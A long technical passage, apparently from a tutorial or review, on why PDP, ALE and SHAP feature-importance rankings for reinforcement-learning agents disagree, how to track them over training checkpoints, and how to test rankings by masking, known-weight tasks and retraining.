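GRANITE builds a similar tree of splits but directly minimises the difference between two explanations that the user chooses. It can therefore reduce disagreement caused by dependence as well as by interactions. Herbinger and colleagues tested it on hourly bicycle rentals with three kinds of model. They measured interactions by comparing individual ICE curves with the PDP, and dependence by comparing the PDP with the M-plot, which averages the output over real states near each feature value. The table shows how much of the original disagreement remained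 on new data, averaged over five random seeds.

| Explanations compared | Model | 2 regions | Up to 4 regions | Up to 8 regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE and PDP | Boosted trees | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| ICE and PDP | Neural network | 26% | 10% | 3% |
| ICE and PDP | Random forest | 30% | 11% | 4% |
| M-plot and PDP | Boosted trees | 36% | 16% | 11% |
| M-plot and PDP | Neural network | 37% | 15% | 11% |
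| M-plot and PDP | Random forest | 37% | 18% | 16% |

A single split removed most of the disagreement in every case, though disagreement caused by dependence between features was harder to eliminate. The experiment measured distances between explanations, not changes in rank. It did not include ALE or an agent, and this comparison used only one dataset. The results are a reason to try a few splits on an agent, but not to expect the same percentages.

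The rentals example also shows why one overall ranking may be inadequate. Whether it was a working day mattered only through interactions with other features. After the early morning, temperature mattered more than the year on non-working days but less on working days. The ranking of an agent's features could similarly change once a robot grasps an object.

Splitting works best when effects change abruptly. If the output is $x_1x_2$ and $x_2$ is normally distributed, the slope for $x_1$ changes smoothly with $x_2$. Splitting at $x_2 = 0$ leaves 36 per cent of the variance in that slope, and even the best division into four regions leaves 12 per cent. More regions would bring closer agreement, but each one adds a separate ranking to read.

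Splitting into regions cannot make the sine and cosine of an angle independent either, because they still depend on each other in every region that contains more than a few isolated angles. Treating them as one group works better, and GRANITE can compare explanations of groups.

A feature used for splitting may also appear unimportant afterwards. In the steering example, $x_2$ is constant within each region and scores 0, although it determines which way the agent steers. A report of regional rankings therefore needs to list the splits. GADGET also reports how much each splitting feature reduced the spread, which gives some indication of its importance.

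### From a pattern of disagreement to its cause

Several causes can operate at once, so it makes sense to start with the cheapest checks, which come first in this table.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The effect curves and SHAP values match, but the ranks differ | Different statistics | Use the same statistic for all three methods |
| Features swap places when the analysis is repeated | Sampling noise | Repeat with new states and new background data |
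| A feature's ALE score changes with the number of intervals | Intervals too wide, or too few states in each | Try narrower intervals and collect more states |
| SHAP ranks a feature high, but its PDP and ALE curves are nearly flat | An interaction that averages out | Plot the ICE curves, then split on the suspected partner and recompute all three scores |
| PDP and ALE disagree, even with many states and narrow intervals | An interaction between dependent features | Check whether the feature depends on its interaction partners, then compare the curves within regions |
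| PDP and marginal SHAP rank a feature high, but ALE ranks it low | Outputs on unrealistic states, possibly with an interaction | Measure how far the altered states lie from real ones, and see whether the most distant ones drive the score |
| Conditional SHAP credits a feature, but the other methods score it near zero | The feature is correlated with one that the agent uses | Change only that feature in saved states and see whether the policy output moves |
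| Credit moves between features that carry the same information | Different treatment of dependence | Score those features as one group |

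## Comparing importance curves over training

An importance curve plots one feature's score against training time, using scores computed at a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the agent saved during training. There appear to be no published curves that compare PDP, ALE and SHAP for the same agent. But several studies have tracked other importance measures over training, and a comparison of the three methods can follow most of their design.

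Training time is easy to confuse with time within an episode. Saulières describes a chart of each feature's importance along an episode of a machine-control task. The agent is the same at every point on the chart, and only its situation changes. Engelhardt and colleagues show how such charts can mislead. In the Swimmer task, the SHAP value for the sideways speed of the robot's tip jumps from strongly positive to strongly negative within a few steps. The feature contributes heavily before and after the jump, and the rotor's action jumps at the same moment. If an agent outputs $2x_1$ and $x_1$ swings between −1 and 1, the SHAP value swings between −2 and 2 although the policy never changes.

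### Scoring a series of checkpoints

1. Save checkpoints throughout training, starting with the untrained network. If the agent rescales its observations using running averages, save those too, because a network with another checkpoint's scaling is a different policy.
2. Collect reference states, a fixed sample of observations for scoring every checkpoint. Draw them from early, middle and late checkpoints of several training runs, and record where each one came from.
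3. Fix the policy output, the background data, the PDP grid, the ALE intervals and SHAP's random seed.
4. Compute the three scores at every checkpoint, using the same statistic for all three methods.
5. Plot importance levels and importance shares against training steps. Add the standard deviation of the policy output and the agent's average return.
6. Score each checkpoint again on its on-policy states, the observations it meets when it acts.
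7. Repeat everything for several training seeds, and plot each run as its own line.

The gaps between checkpoints need to be shorter than the changes of interest. *Unveiling the Black Box* (Goel, Moore and colleagues, 2025) followed an agent over 50 training episodes of attacking a large simulated computer network. Between episodes 19 and 25, the agent went from exploring to choosing actions with near-certainty, before its return fell. Checkpoints only at episodes 10 and 40 would show that something had changed, but not whether the feature ranking changed before the return did.

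Plotting a separate line for each run matters because averaging can make an abrupt change look gradual. Suppose one feature abruptly overtakes another after 20,000 steps in one run and after 60,000 in another. The averaged curves would show a slow change that didn't happen in either run.

SHAP takes most of the computation. With 8 features, 1,000 states and 20 intervals, each checkpoint needs 168,000 policy evaluations for PDP and 16,000 for ALE. Kernel SHAP needs about 25.6 million if it uses all 256 subsets of features and 100 background states. Twenty checkpoints from each of five runs bring the SHAP total to about 2.6 billion. Explaining 200 states with 50 background states cuts this by a factor of ten but makes the scores noisier.

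Using the same states and random draws at every checkpoint makes the curves smoother, because part of the sampling error is the same at each checkpoint and cancels in the differences between them. That shared error remains in the importance values, so a smooth curve can still be wrong. Recomputing the values at a few checkpoints with a second set of reference states gives some idea of the error.

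A fixed sample can still be biased toward one stage of training. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) studied agents learning the Atari game Breakout, taking all their inputs from games played by a fully trained agent. This was reasonable because they wanted to know when the agents began to respond to tunnels through a wall of bricks, which early agents rarely dig. But it meant scoring the early agents on situations they had seldom met. With a sample that mixes states from early and late agents, one can compute a separate curve for each group and check whether the curves agree.

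### Why a curve moves

An importance curve can change during training because the policy's output changes scale, the agent visits different states, or the policy comes to rely more on some features relative to others. A simple policy illustrates how to tell these three causes apart.

For example, an agent with two actions might have log-odds for the first action of $2x_1 + x_2$ early in training and $6x_1 + 3x_2$ late in training. The reference states give each feature a standard deviation of 1, and a feature's score is the standard deviation of its effect on the log-odds. PDP, ALE and marginal SHAP then give the same scores, because the function is additive. The scores rise from 2 and 1 to 6 and 3, but the features' shares of the total stay at 67 and 33 per cent.

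In every state, the late agent's more probable action is the same as the early agent's, but the late agent takes it with higher probability. At $x_1 = x_2 = 0.5$, the probability of the first action rises from 0.82 to 0.99. If both agents always took the more probable action, they would behave identically.

Suppose the late agent has learned to keep $x_1$ close to zero, like the skilled pole-balancing agent described earlier. In the states it visits, $x_1$ has a standard deviation of only 0.25, while that of $x_2$ is still 1. The on-policy scores are $6 \times 0.25 = 1.5$ for $x_1$ and 3 for $x_2$, so the order reverses. Someone who used only on-policy states would see the score of $x_1$ fall from 2 to 1.5 and might conclude that the agent relies on it less, even though its weight has tripled. All three methods show the same reversal, so agreement between them does not guard against this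 mistake.

Scoring both policies on both sets of states separates the causes. Each cell gives the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$.

| | States from the early agent | States from the late agent |
|---|---|---|
| Early policy, $2x_1 + x_2$ | 2 and 1 | 0.5 and 1 |
| Late policy, $6x_1 + 3x_2$ | 6 and 3 | 1.5 and 3 |

Moving down a column changes only the policy, and both scores triple. Moving along a row changes only the states, and the score of $x_1$ falls to a quarter of its value. The early policy would also have ranked $x_2$ first on the late agent's states, so the reversal comes entirely from the states. A late policy of $3x_1 + 6x_2$ would have been a real change in relative reliance, with scores of 3 and 6 on the early agent's states.

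For a nonlinear policy the split is less clear, because the effect of changing the policy may depend on the states used, so it is safer to report all four cells. Reference states are better for studying what the policy has learned, and on-policy states for studying what drives its actions in normal operation.

Importance shares correct for the change of scale in this example. Dividing each score by the standard deviation of the output, as Engelhardt and colleagues do for robot actions, also corrects for it and gives 0.89 for $x_1$ on the reference states both early and late. Both corrections are unreliable for a barely trained network whose output hardly varies, because dividing by a number close to zero magnifies estimation errors. A gap in a share curve is better than a point that changes completely when SHAP is rerun on the same checkpoint.

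The choice of output also affects the shape of the curves. When the log-odds triple in the example, the PDP scores for the *probability* of the first action rise by only about a quarter on the reference states, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Scores from the two outputs can also move in opposite directions. As the network attacker that Goel and colleagues followed became nearly certain, the gap between its two highest logits rose sharply. Scores computed from logits would probably have risen too, while scores computed from the probability of its favoured action would have dropped towards zero.

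### Comparing the curves of different methods

A natural first step is to plot Kendall's $\tau$ between each pair of methods at every checkpoint. Low values at the start may mean little, because the scores of an untrained network are often small and close together, so their order is mostly noise. As training spreads the scores apart, $\tau$ tends to rise even if the methods measure the same things as before. Each method's agreement with itself on new states, computed at the same checkpoints, shows how much of the rise comes from less noisy rankings.

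The next comparison is when one feature overtakes another. This happens at the same time in levels and in shares, because computing shares divides both features by the same total. The gap between checkpoints limits how precisely the crossing can be timed. Two noisy curves that run close together may cross many times, so it makes sense to count a crossing only if the new order lasts for several checkpoints.

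The choice of statistic can greatly change when one feature appears to overtake another. In the earlier braking example, the output is a speed reading plus a weighted warning flag, which is on in 5 per cent of states. Suppose the flag's weight starts at zero and grows by 1 every 10,000 training steps. The flag overtakes speed after about 46,000 steps by standard deviation, but after about 84,000 by mean absolute value. PDP and ALE are usually scored by the first statistic and SHAP by the second, so SHAP would seem to lag the other two by 38,000 steps, although all three methods recover the same effects at every checkpoint.

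A gap between methods that opens partway through training may also show when the agent began to combine two features. Suppose the output is $x_1 + c\,x_1x_2$, where the features are independent, each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and $c$ grows from 0 to 1 during training. The PDP and ALE scores of $x_2$ stay at 0 because its effect averages to 0 over $x_1$, while its SHAP score rises from 0 to 0.5. ICE curves from checkpoints before and after the gap opens can confirm the change.

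Any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, so correlating two methods' importance curves directly can overstate their agreement. Suppose PDP scores a feature at 1, 2, 5, 6, 9 and 10 over six checkpoints, and SHAP scores it at 1, 4, 5, 8, 9 and 12. The correlation is 0.96. But the changes between checkpoints are 1, 3, 1, 3, 1 for PDP and 3, 1, 3, 1, 3 for SHAP, and their correlation is −1 because the PDP score rises most when the SHAP score rises least.

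Correlating the changes avoids this problem if the changes are in shares rather than levels. If the output grows in scale, the levels jump under every method at once, so changes in level correlate too. Taking differences also increases noise. If the errors at two checkpoints are independent, the error variance of the difference is the sum of their variances. Changes between closely spaced checkpoints may be mostly noise, so longer gaps work better. Scoring the two methods on different halves of the reference states prevents shared sampling errors from inflating the correlation.

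A researcher with several training runs can compute a baseline by correlating changes in PDP importance in one run with changes in SHAP importance in another run that used the same settings. This correlation will often be positive, because such runs tend to pass through similar stages. If the correlation between PDP and SHAP within a single run is no higher than this baseline, the methods agree about the usual course of training but may not agree about anything particular to that run.

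### SHAP at early and late checkpoints

The closest published evidence, other than a bidding agent with known weights, is SHAP scores from a few points in training. The next section uses the bidding agent as a test.

The compressed-air controller described earlier observes the air pressure, three forecasts of demand and the current levels of three compressors. One compressor's level ranked first early in training, and pressure ranked first later. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* describes pressure and the first forecast as the dominant features of trained agents, but that compressor's level still ranks above the forecast in the paper's SHAP scores for this agent. The ranking therefore changed less than the paper's summary suggests.

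The SHAP analysis used randomly generated states (1,024 for the background and 120 to explain), so a shift in the states the agent visits is unlikely to explain the change in ranking. A change in output scale cannot reorder features either. The remaining explanations are a change in how much the network relies on each feature relative to the others, or chance. After five iterations, the network may still be close to its random starting weights, and another seed might have put a different feature first. Comparing early checkpoints from several seeds would distinguish between these two explanations.

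The explained output was also the sum of all the agent's actions, so a feature that shifts work from one compressor to another, raising one setting and lowering the other equally, would score zero at both stages. The researchers also averaged the absolute gradient of the policy output over 800 random states. For the trained agent, this ranked the first forecast above all three compressor levels, whereas SHAP did not. They did not report gradients for the early agent, so it is unknown whether the two methods agree on what changed between the two stages.

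Goel and colleagues applied SHAP and LIME at two checkpoints, episodes 10 and 25, to explain the action that the agent came to prefer, a remote probe for Linux machines. At episode 10, both methods gave small scores to many features. At episode 25, both gave most weight to a feature that records successful Linux probes.

The SHAP values also grew, which Goel and colleagues interpret as increasing confidence. Over the same 15 episodes, the range of the agent's logits grew nearly twelvefold, from about [−0.75, 0.5] to about [−7, 7.5]. SHAP values for a logit would grow with that range even if every feature kept the same share. The concentration on one feature is better evidence of a change in reliance, although the comparison is by eye and gives no figures for the features' shares. The comparison also follows an action chosen because it won in the end, so its scores were expected to grow.

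*SafeRL-Lite* may mislabel the feature that comes to dominate its longer SHAP record of a pole-balancing agent. The paper calls this feature, feature 0, the pole's angle. In the standard version of the task, documented in Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, feature 0 is the cart's position and feature 2 is the pole's angle. Unless the software reorders the observations, which the paper does not mention, the dominant curve belongs to the cart's position.

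A separate table in the paper gives the pole's angle the highest mean SHAP value, 0.416, and the cart's position the lowest, 0.065. If those labels are right, the table and the curve seem to conflict. If the table has the same labelling error, it can't be used to check the curve. The paper treats the high ranking of the pole's angle as a sign that SHAP matches the physics of the task, but it is easy to find a plausible explanation for whichever curve is highest. Someone could identify the feature in a minute by moving the pole in the simulator and seeing which input changes. The curves also describe estimated returns rather than the choice between pushing left and right.

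### Longer records from Atari agents

The Breakout study by Lapuschkin and colleagues is older but much more thorough. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The player can score quickly by opening a tunnel through the wall, which lets the ball bounce around above it. The researchers trained six networks for 200 epochs of 100,000 updates each, saved a checkpoint after every epoch, and gave all the checkpoints the same frames.

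They measured importance with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the network's output backwards through its layers and divides it among the pixels. For each object, they divided the average relevance of its pixels by the average over the whole frame. They needed this correction because better-trained networks predict higher returns, and LRP divides up the entire output. SHAP divides up only the difference from the average output, so an equal rise in all states would not affect SHAP values.

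The ball gained relevance first, before the networks could play well, and the paddle followed a few epochs later. Relevance on the tunnel area began to grow after about 40 to 50 epochs and levelled off around epoch 80. A network with one fewer convolutional layer (a layer that detects local patterns in the image) picked out the ball and paddle about five epochs later, and a larger memory of past games delayed the shift towards the tunnel but made it more abrupt.

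Lapuschkin and colleagues repeated the analysis with gradients on the same networks, and the tunnel received no weight at any stage. The LRP curves show a major shift in what the agent uses that does not appear in the gradient curves. A gradient measures how much a small change to a pixel would alter the output, while LRP estimates how much the pixel contributed to it. A PDP's slope and a SHAP value differ in much the same way, so their curves over training could also diverge.

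The LRP result does not prove that the agents aimed for the tunnel. *ToyBox* (2018) tested other Breakout agents on boards where a tunnel needed only one more brick removed. The agents hit the ball to predictable places whatever the board looked like. One, trained for 10 million steps, favoured the right side, and another, trained for 50 million, favoured the centre column. Lapuschkin's agents may have behaved differently, but their networks estimated returns, and a tunnel could affect those estimates simply because it predicts a high score.

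*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closest to the design needed to compare PDP, ALE and SHAP. Beylier, Selder and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on four Atari games, and used LRP to compute each object's share of importance on the same input frames throughout training. Because the frames are fixed, changes in the shares can't come from changes in which states the agent visits. Using shares also removes any change in scale common to all objects.

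In Breakout, the importance shares of the bricks and the displayed score fell at first for all four algorithms, while those of the ball and paddle rose. This happened before the agents' scores improved noticeably. The bricks' share later climbed back to about 60 per cent for DQN and QR-DQN, which learn to estimate returns, but stayed near 20 per cent for A2C and PPO, which learn a policy directly. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, DQN and QR-DQN lost nearly all of their score, while A2C and PPO played about as well as before.

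Beylier and colleagues repeated the analysis with two gradient methods and one that alters the input. All three again showed the algorithms starting with similar profiles and ending with different ones, with DQN and QR-DQN relying heavily on the bricks. This is the best available evidence that the broad shape of importance curves can stay the same when the method changes. It covers the order of events and large differences between algorithms, but does not establish that the methods agree on when curves cross or how much importance changes between checkpoints.

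The study also compared fixed frames with new frames at each evaluation and found similar results, which seems to conflict with the log-odds example. But every frame had to contain all the objects under study without overlap, which limited how much the two sets could differ. When an agent learns to hold a joint angle or a pole nearly still, the spread of its inputs changes far more.

In a test with a simulated human arm, the agents' relative reliance on their inputs changed for a known reason. The agents had to press whichever of four buttons matched a coloured screen. When the buttons stayed in place, an agent could find them largely from its sense of the arm's position. When Beylier and colleagues moved the buttons at random during training, the agents relied significantly more on seeing the buttons, relative to their other inputs. The only other method reported as a check on this result,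 a gradient-based one, also showed the increase.

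## Testing which ranking to believe

Agreement between the three rankings does not prove that they identify the features behind an agent's actions. Suppose an agent takes whichever of two actions has the higher logit, and the logit of action 1 exceeds that of action 2 by $5 + x$, where $x$ is a standard normal feature. PDP and ALE give $x$ a score of 1, marginal SHAP gives it 0.80, and its importance share is 100 per cent under all three methods. But the agent switches to action 2 only when $x$ falls below −5, which happens in about 3 states in 10 million.

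A second feature can make the ranking misleading. Let the margin be $5 + x - 10B$, where $B$ is an independent warning flag that equals 1 in 0.5% of states and 0 otherwise. The last column shows how often the action changes when we replace the feature with its average.

| Feature | Standard deviation of effect | Mean absolute effect | States where the action changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1.00 | 0.80 | 3 in 10 million |
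| $B$ | 0.71 | 0.10 | 1 in 200 |

All three methods rank $x$ first with either statistic, although the flag causes nearly every change of action. They agree because the margin is additive, and they describe the margin correctly, but it would be a mistake to read their ranking as one for the choice of action. The difference between the margin and the choice of action is smaller if the agent samples its actions according to their probabilities. With the original margin of $5 + x$, it would then take action 2 in about 1.1 per cent of states, or 0.7 per cent if $x$ always had its average value.

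Checking a ranking therefore requires evidence from outside the ranking. The tests below run roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Test | Extra work | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the policy output from the curves | Almost none | Whether the curves account for the output |
| Mask a feature in saved states | One more policy evaluation per state | Whether the agent's immediate choice depends on the feature |
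| Mask a feature while the agent acts | New episodes for each feature | Whether the agent's return depends on the feature |
| Use a task with known weights | A new task and several trained agents | Whether a method recovers the expected order in that task |
| Retrain without the feature | New training runs for each feature | Whether an agent can learn the task without it |

### Rebuilding the policy output

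The test by Selbæk and Hammer, which adds up the heights of a method's effect curves and compares the total with the model's output, also works on a policy. To get curves from SHAP, they average each feature's SHAP values within 20 intervals. They also try a refitted version, which multiplies each curve by a fitted coefficient before adding it. The table gives the average $R^2$ on their real datasets:

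| Source of the curves | $R^2$, curves as they are | $R^2$, refitted |
|---|---|---|
| PDP | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| Average model output near each feature value | – | 0.781 |

SHAP beat PDP on 12 of the 13 datasets, while PDP and ALE were too close to separate. Refitting cut SHAP's lead over PDP from 0.096 to 0.018, which suggests most of the lead came from the size of the curves rather than their shape. Size matters for a feature ranking because the importance score measures how much a curve varies.

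PDP's errors in size were largest when the model was smooth and the features were strongly correlated. At a correlation of 0.85, refitting raised $R^2$ from 0.54 to 0.81 for a neural network, but only from 0.91 to 0.94 for a random forest. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that smooth models return outputs that are too large or too small for unrealistic inputs, although they did not test this. Most agents are neural networks, so it is worth refitting the curves on some episodes and scoring them on others. A large gain from refitting suggests that the curves have the wrong size.

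The last row of the table is a control that uses no explanation method, and its refitted $R^2$ is still 0.781. A refitted $R^2$ of 0.8 is therefore weak evidence for a method. PDP and SHAP beat the control by a statistically significant margin, but ALE did not ($p = 0.08$).

Rebuilding the output from the curves also cannot settle disagreements about interactions. In the earlier steering example, with output $x_1x_2 + 0.3x_3$, the PDP, ALE and SHAP curves each explain only 8 per cent of the variance. Averaging the SHAP values into curves removes the interaction that SHAP detected. The low $R^2$ shows that something is missing, but not that SHAP was right to rank the heading first. In the warning-flag example, all three methods rebuild the margin perfectly but still rank the wrong feature first for the choice of action.

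### Masking a feature in saved states

Masking replaces a feature's value with one that carries no information about the current state, such as the feature's average or its value in a randomly chosen state. If $a(x)$ is the action that the agent takes in state $x$, and $\tilde{x}^{(i)}_j$ is the $i$-th saved state with feature $j$ masked, then the share of actions that change is

$$C_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[a\left(\tilde{x}^{(i)}_j\right) \neq a\left(x^{(i)}\right)\right].$$

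For continuous actions, we can use the mean absolute change in the action, divided by the action's standard deviation.

In the steering example, replacing the heading with its value from a random state reverses the steering direction half the time, while replacing the crosswind never does. This again favours SHAP's ranking.

*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into standard tests for explanations of agents. The benchmark includes a moon lander, a pole-balancing task and a commercial basketball game with 520 features. Two of its tests mask features by replacing them with a reference value such as zero. Masking the features an explanation ranks as important should change the agent's action, and masking the unimportant ones should not. Two more tests slightly alter the important or unimportant features and measure how much the model's output changes.

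These tests can contradict each other. If the margin is $5 + x$, a slight change to $x$ always changes the margin, but masking $x$ almost never changes the action. Zero can also be a poor reference value. In the pole-balancing task, an angle of zero means that the pole is upright, so masking the angle gives the agent a false reading of an upright pole instead of just removing the information.

The benchmark covers seven explanation methods for agents with numerical features, but not PDP or ALE. Anyone can run the same tests on PDP and ALE rankings by masking the top $k$ features from each. Two methods with the same top $k$ features will get identical results, so the test is informative only where those features differ.

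Selbæk and Hammer provide some evidence that masking tests work. They damaged explanations of prediction models and checked whether six quality measures gave the intact versions better scores. A measure that replaces random sets of features with their averages did so in 98 per cent of comparisons, and one that rebuilds the output did so in 97 per cent. Two measures that favour explanations with importance concentrated on a few features did so only about a third of the time, so the dominance of one feature in a ranking is no reason to trust it more.

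### Masking a feature while the agent acts

Changing one action may have no lasting effect, or it may end the episode. To find out, we have to run the agent with the feature masked throughout and measure its return.

For the lander and the five robots described earlier, Engelhardt and colleagues replaced one feature at a time with its average, ran the agent for 100 episodes, and correlated the average return with the features' SHAP scores. If SHAP scores reflect how much each feature matters to return, replacing a high-scoring feature should leave a low return, so the correlation should be strongly negative.

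| Task | Features | Correlation between SHAP score and masked return |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | −0.91 |
| LunarLander | 8 | −0.83 |
| Walker2d | 17 | −0.69 |
| Ant | 27 | −0.56 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | −0.53 |
| Hopper | 11 | −0.04 |

For Ant and HalfCheetah, SHAP scores account for only about 30 per cent of the variation in return. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, return fell to nearly the same low level whichever feature was missing. This left little variation for any ranking to predict, so the result is weak evidence that SHAP ranked Hopper's features wrongly.

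In the other exceptions, masking a low-scoring feature sharply reduced the return, and videos showed the robots falling over or reaching a state that ended the episode. A feature that guides small balancing corrections may have little effect on the torques but a large effect on the return. Engelhardt and colleagues suggest that interactions between features might also contribute, but they leave the question open.

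Average returns can hide a split between very good and very bad episodes. The Swimmer's returns split this way when it could not observe the angle of its front tip. It could still observe how fast the tip was turning, but this speed is zero at both ends of the swing, so the agent had to guess which side the tip was on. The average suggests mediocre swimming, while a plot of all the returns shows the split.

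Masking features one at a time can also miss features that can substitute for each other. Engelhardt and colleagues found that masking several features together often destroyed performance even when masking each one alone did little harm. An unchanged return also does not prove that the agent ignores a feature. In the earlier road-sign example, the sign determines which of two equally good routes the car takes, so masking it can change the route without changing the return.

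Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, compared SHAP with the effect of removing information from agents that defend a simulated computer network. They divided the agents' observations into three groups: which machines the attacker had gained access to, which it had scanned, and whether the defender's previous action had succeeded. The agents received only penalties, so the best possible score was zero.

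For one agent, which faced an attacker that explored the network, mean reward fell from about −18 to −781 without the access information and to −45 without the scan information. SHAP also ranked access above scans. Two other agents faced an attacker that already knew the network's layout, and one of them lost the most reward without the scan information. Foley and colleagues nevertheless conclude that access matters most for every agent, which matches their SHAP ranking.

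With only three groups, two unrelated rankings would rank the same group first one time in three, so agreement here is weak evidence. Foley and colleagues also do not specify whether they masked the information in trained agents or retrained the agents without it.

Neither study computed PDP or ALE scores. To choose between the three methods, one could mask each feature, measure how much return the agent loses, and calculate Kendall's $\tau$ between those losses and each method's ranking. Masking only the features that the methods rank differently takes less computation.

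### The objection that masking creates unfamiliar states

Masking can also create unrealistic states, such as one where a joint's angle stays at its average while its velocity is nonzero. A fall in return might then reflect how the agent behaves in unrealistic states more than how much it usually relies on the angle. PDP and marginal SHAP also use unrealistic states, so a masking test could favour their rankings over ALE's for that reason alone.

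The earlier agent with output $10(x_1 - x_2)$, where $x_1$ is its current position and $x_2$ its previous one, shows how large this effect can be. At $x_1 = 0.52$ and $x_2 = 0.50$, the output is 0.2. Masking $x_1$ with its average of zero changes the output to −5, which is 25 times as large and has the opposite sign. If the agent moves at most 0.02 per step, a realistic replacement for $x_1$ lies between 0.48 and 0.52 and changes the output by at most 0.4.

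One reply is that the large change is real, because the policy does respond strongly to each position reading, and a faulty sensor would cause this failure. The objection is stronger when the aim is to describe normal operation.

For normal operation, we can take the replacement value from a saved state in which the other features are similar. This keeps the masked state realistic, but a feature that duplicates another will appear unimportant even if the policy relies on it heavily, because the replacement will be almost the same as the original value.

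Masking the feature for a single step and then restoring it also helps, because an agent whose feature stays masked can drift further from familiar states with every action. Another check is to replace the feature's value with its average, its value from a random state, and its value from a similar state, and compare the results. If the disputed features keep the same order under all three replacements, unfamiliar inputs are unlikely to explain that order.

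### A task with known weights

Another way to avoid unfamiliar states is to build a task with independent features, because every combination of their values is then realistic. The designer can also control how much each feature should matter. Chen (2023) built such a task for *From Kernel to Permutation Estimator*, using a simulator of online advertising auctions. The agent observed eight features and chose how much to bid. Each feature was a random number multiplied by a fixed weight. A larger weight gave the feature a wider range, and Chen expected this to give it more influence on the bids.

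The table compares SHAP rankings with the sizes of the weights in four settings. The last column leaves out the feature with zero weight and any pairs of features whose weights are equally large. Guessing would order 9 of the remaining 18 pairs correctly on average.

| Weights of features 1 to 8 | Distribution before weighting | SHAP rank of the feature with weight ±8 | Pairs in the expected order |
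|---|---|---|---|
| −4, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 | Normal | 1 | 15 of 18 |
| 4, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2, −4, −8 | Normal | 2 | 13 of 18 |
| 1, 4, −2, 8, −4, −1, 0, 2 | Normal | 2 | 16 of 18 |
| −4, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 | Uniform | 1 | 16 of 18 |

Chen concludes that the rankings follow the weights, but the match is only approximate. SHAP always ranked the zero-weight feature last. That feature equals zero in every state, so its SHAP value is zero for any policy, and the result tests the code rather than the method.

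The weights in the first two rows differ only in sign, and a normal variable centred on zero has the same distribution after a change of sign, so the two agents faced statistically the same task. But feature 2 fell from second place to seventh, and Kendall's $\tau$ between the two rankings is only 0.24 for the seven features that vary. Chen trained one agent per setting, so these differences may come from chance in training. Training several agents per setting would show how much of the mismatch with the weights is due to SHAP.

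The weights also do not determine the true ranking exactly. When Chen gave all eight features the same weight, their SHAP scores still differed, partly because the advertisements in the simulator respond differently to each feature. A stricter test would use a hand-written policy, such as $2x_1 + x_2$, for which the correct scores are known. But this would not show how well a method works on a trained network.

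Chen also saved a copy of the agent every three iterations during a 50-iteration training run and computed exact SHAP values for each copy. The SHAP scores, the average bid and the agent's profit all settled after about nine iterations. This suggests that SHAP importance curves level off when the policy does, but the evidence comes from one run and does not show that the curves settled at the right levels.

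The same set-up would suit a comparison with PDP and ALE, since training took only one to two hours. But its features are independent, so it could not test how the methods handle dependent features.

### Retraining without the feature

Retraining also avoids unfamiliar inputs, because the new agent never sees the missing feature. Selbæk and Hammer mention ROAR, an established test of explanations that retrains prediction models on data with features removed. For agents, retraining measures something different from masking. Suppose two sensors give identical readings and the agent uses only the first. Masking the first sensor ruins the agent's performance, but a new agent trained without it can use the second and do equally well.

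Engelhardt and colleagues tried retraining on Hopper. The original agent had an average return of about 3,660, and masking any one of its 11 features made its performance collapse. They then trained a new agent for each feature, with that feature set to zero throughout. Eight of the 11 new agents reached returns of around 3,000 or more. The exceptions were the agents trained without the torso angle, the thigh angle or the foot's angular velocity.

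The original agent therefore depended on features that the task does not strictly require. Its SHAP scores correlated only weakly (0.21) with the new agents' returns, and there was no reason to expect the two to be related. Retraining can help an engineer decide which sensors to install, but it is not a valid way to judge a ranking of the features that an existing agent uses.

### What to report

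A comparison of the three rankings should include the items below. The last column is an invented example for a pole-balancing agent.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy output | The exact number explained, and the action it refers to | Log-odds of pushing left |
| States | How many, from how many episodes, and from which checkpoints | 2,000 states from 200 episodes of the final agent |
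| Background data | Size, source and selection method, and whether SHAP is marginal or conditional | 200 random states from the same episodes, marginal SHAP |
| Statistic | How each curve or set of SHAP values becomes a score, with the grid and intervals | Standard deviation over states for all three methods, 20 quantile intervals |
| Repeat-run variation | Each method's agreement with itself on new states, and the number of training seeds | Average $\tau$ over ten batches: PDP 0.85, ALE 0.80, SHAP 0.75; five seeds |
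| Agreement | $\tau$ and top-$k$ overlap for each pair of methods | $\tau$ of 0.67 for PDP and ALE, 0.67 for PDP and SHAP, 0.33 for ALE and SHAP; top-2 overlap of 1 for each pair |
| Test | Which test, which replacement values, and the results for disputed features | Values from similar states; masking the angle changed 30% of actions, masking the angular velocity 18% |
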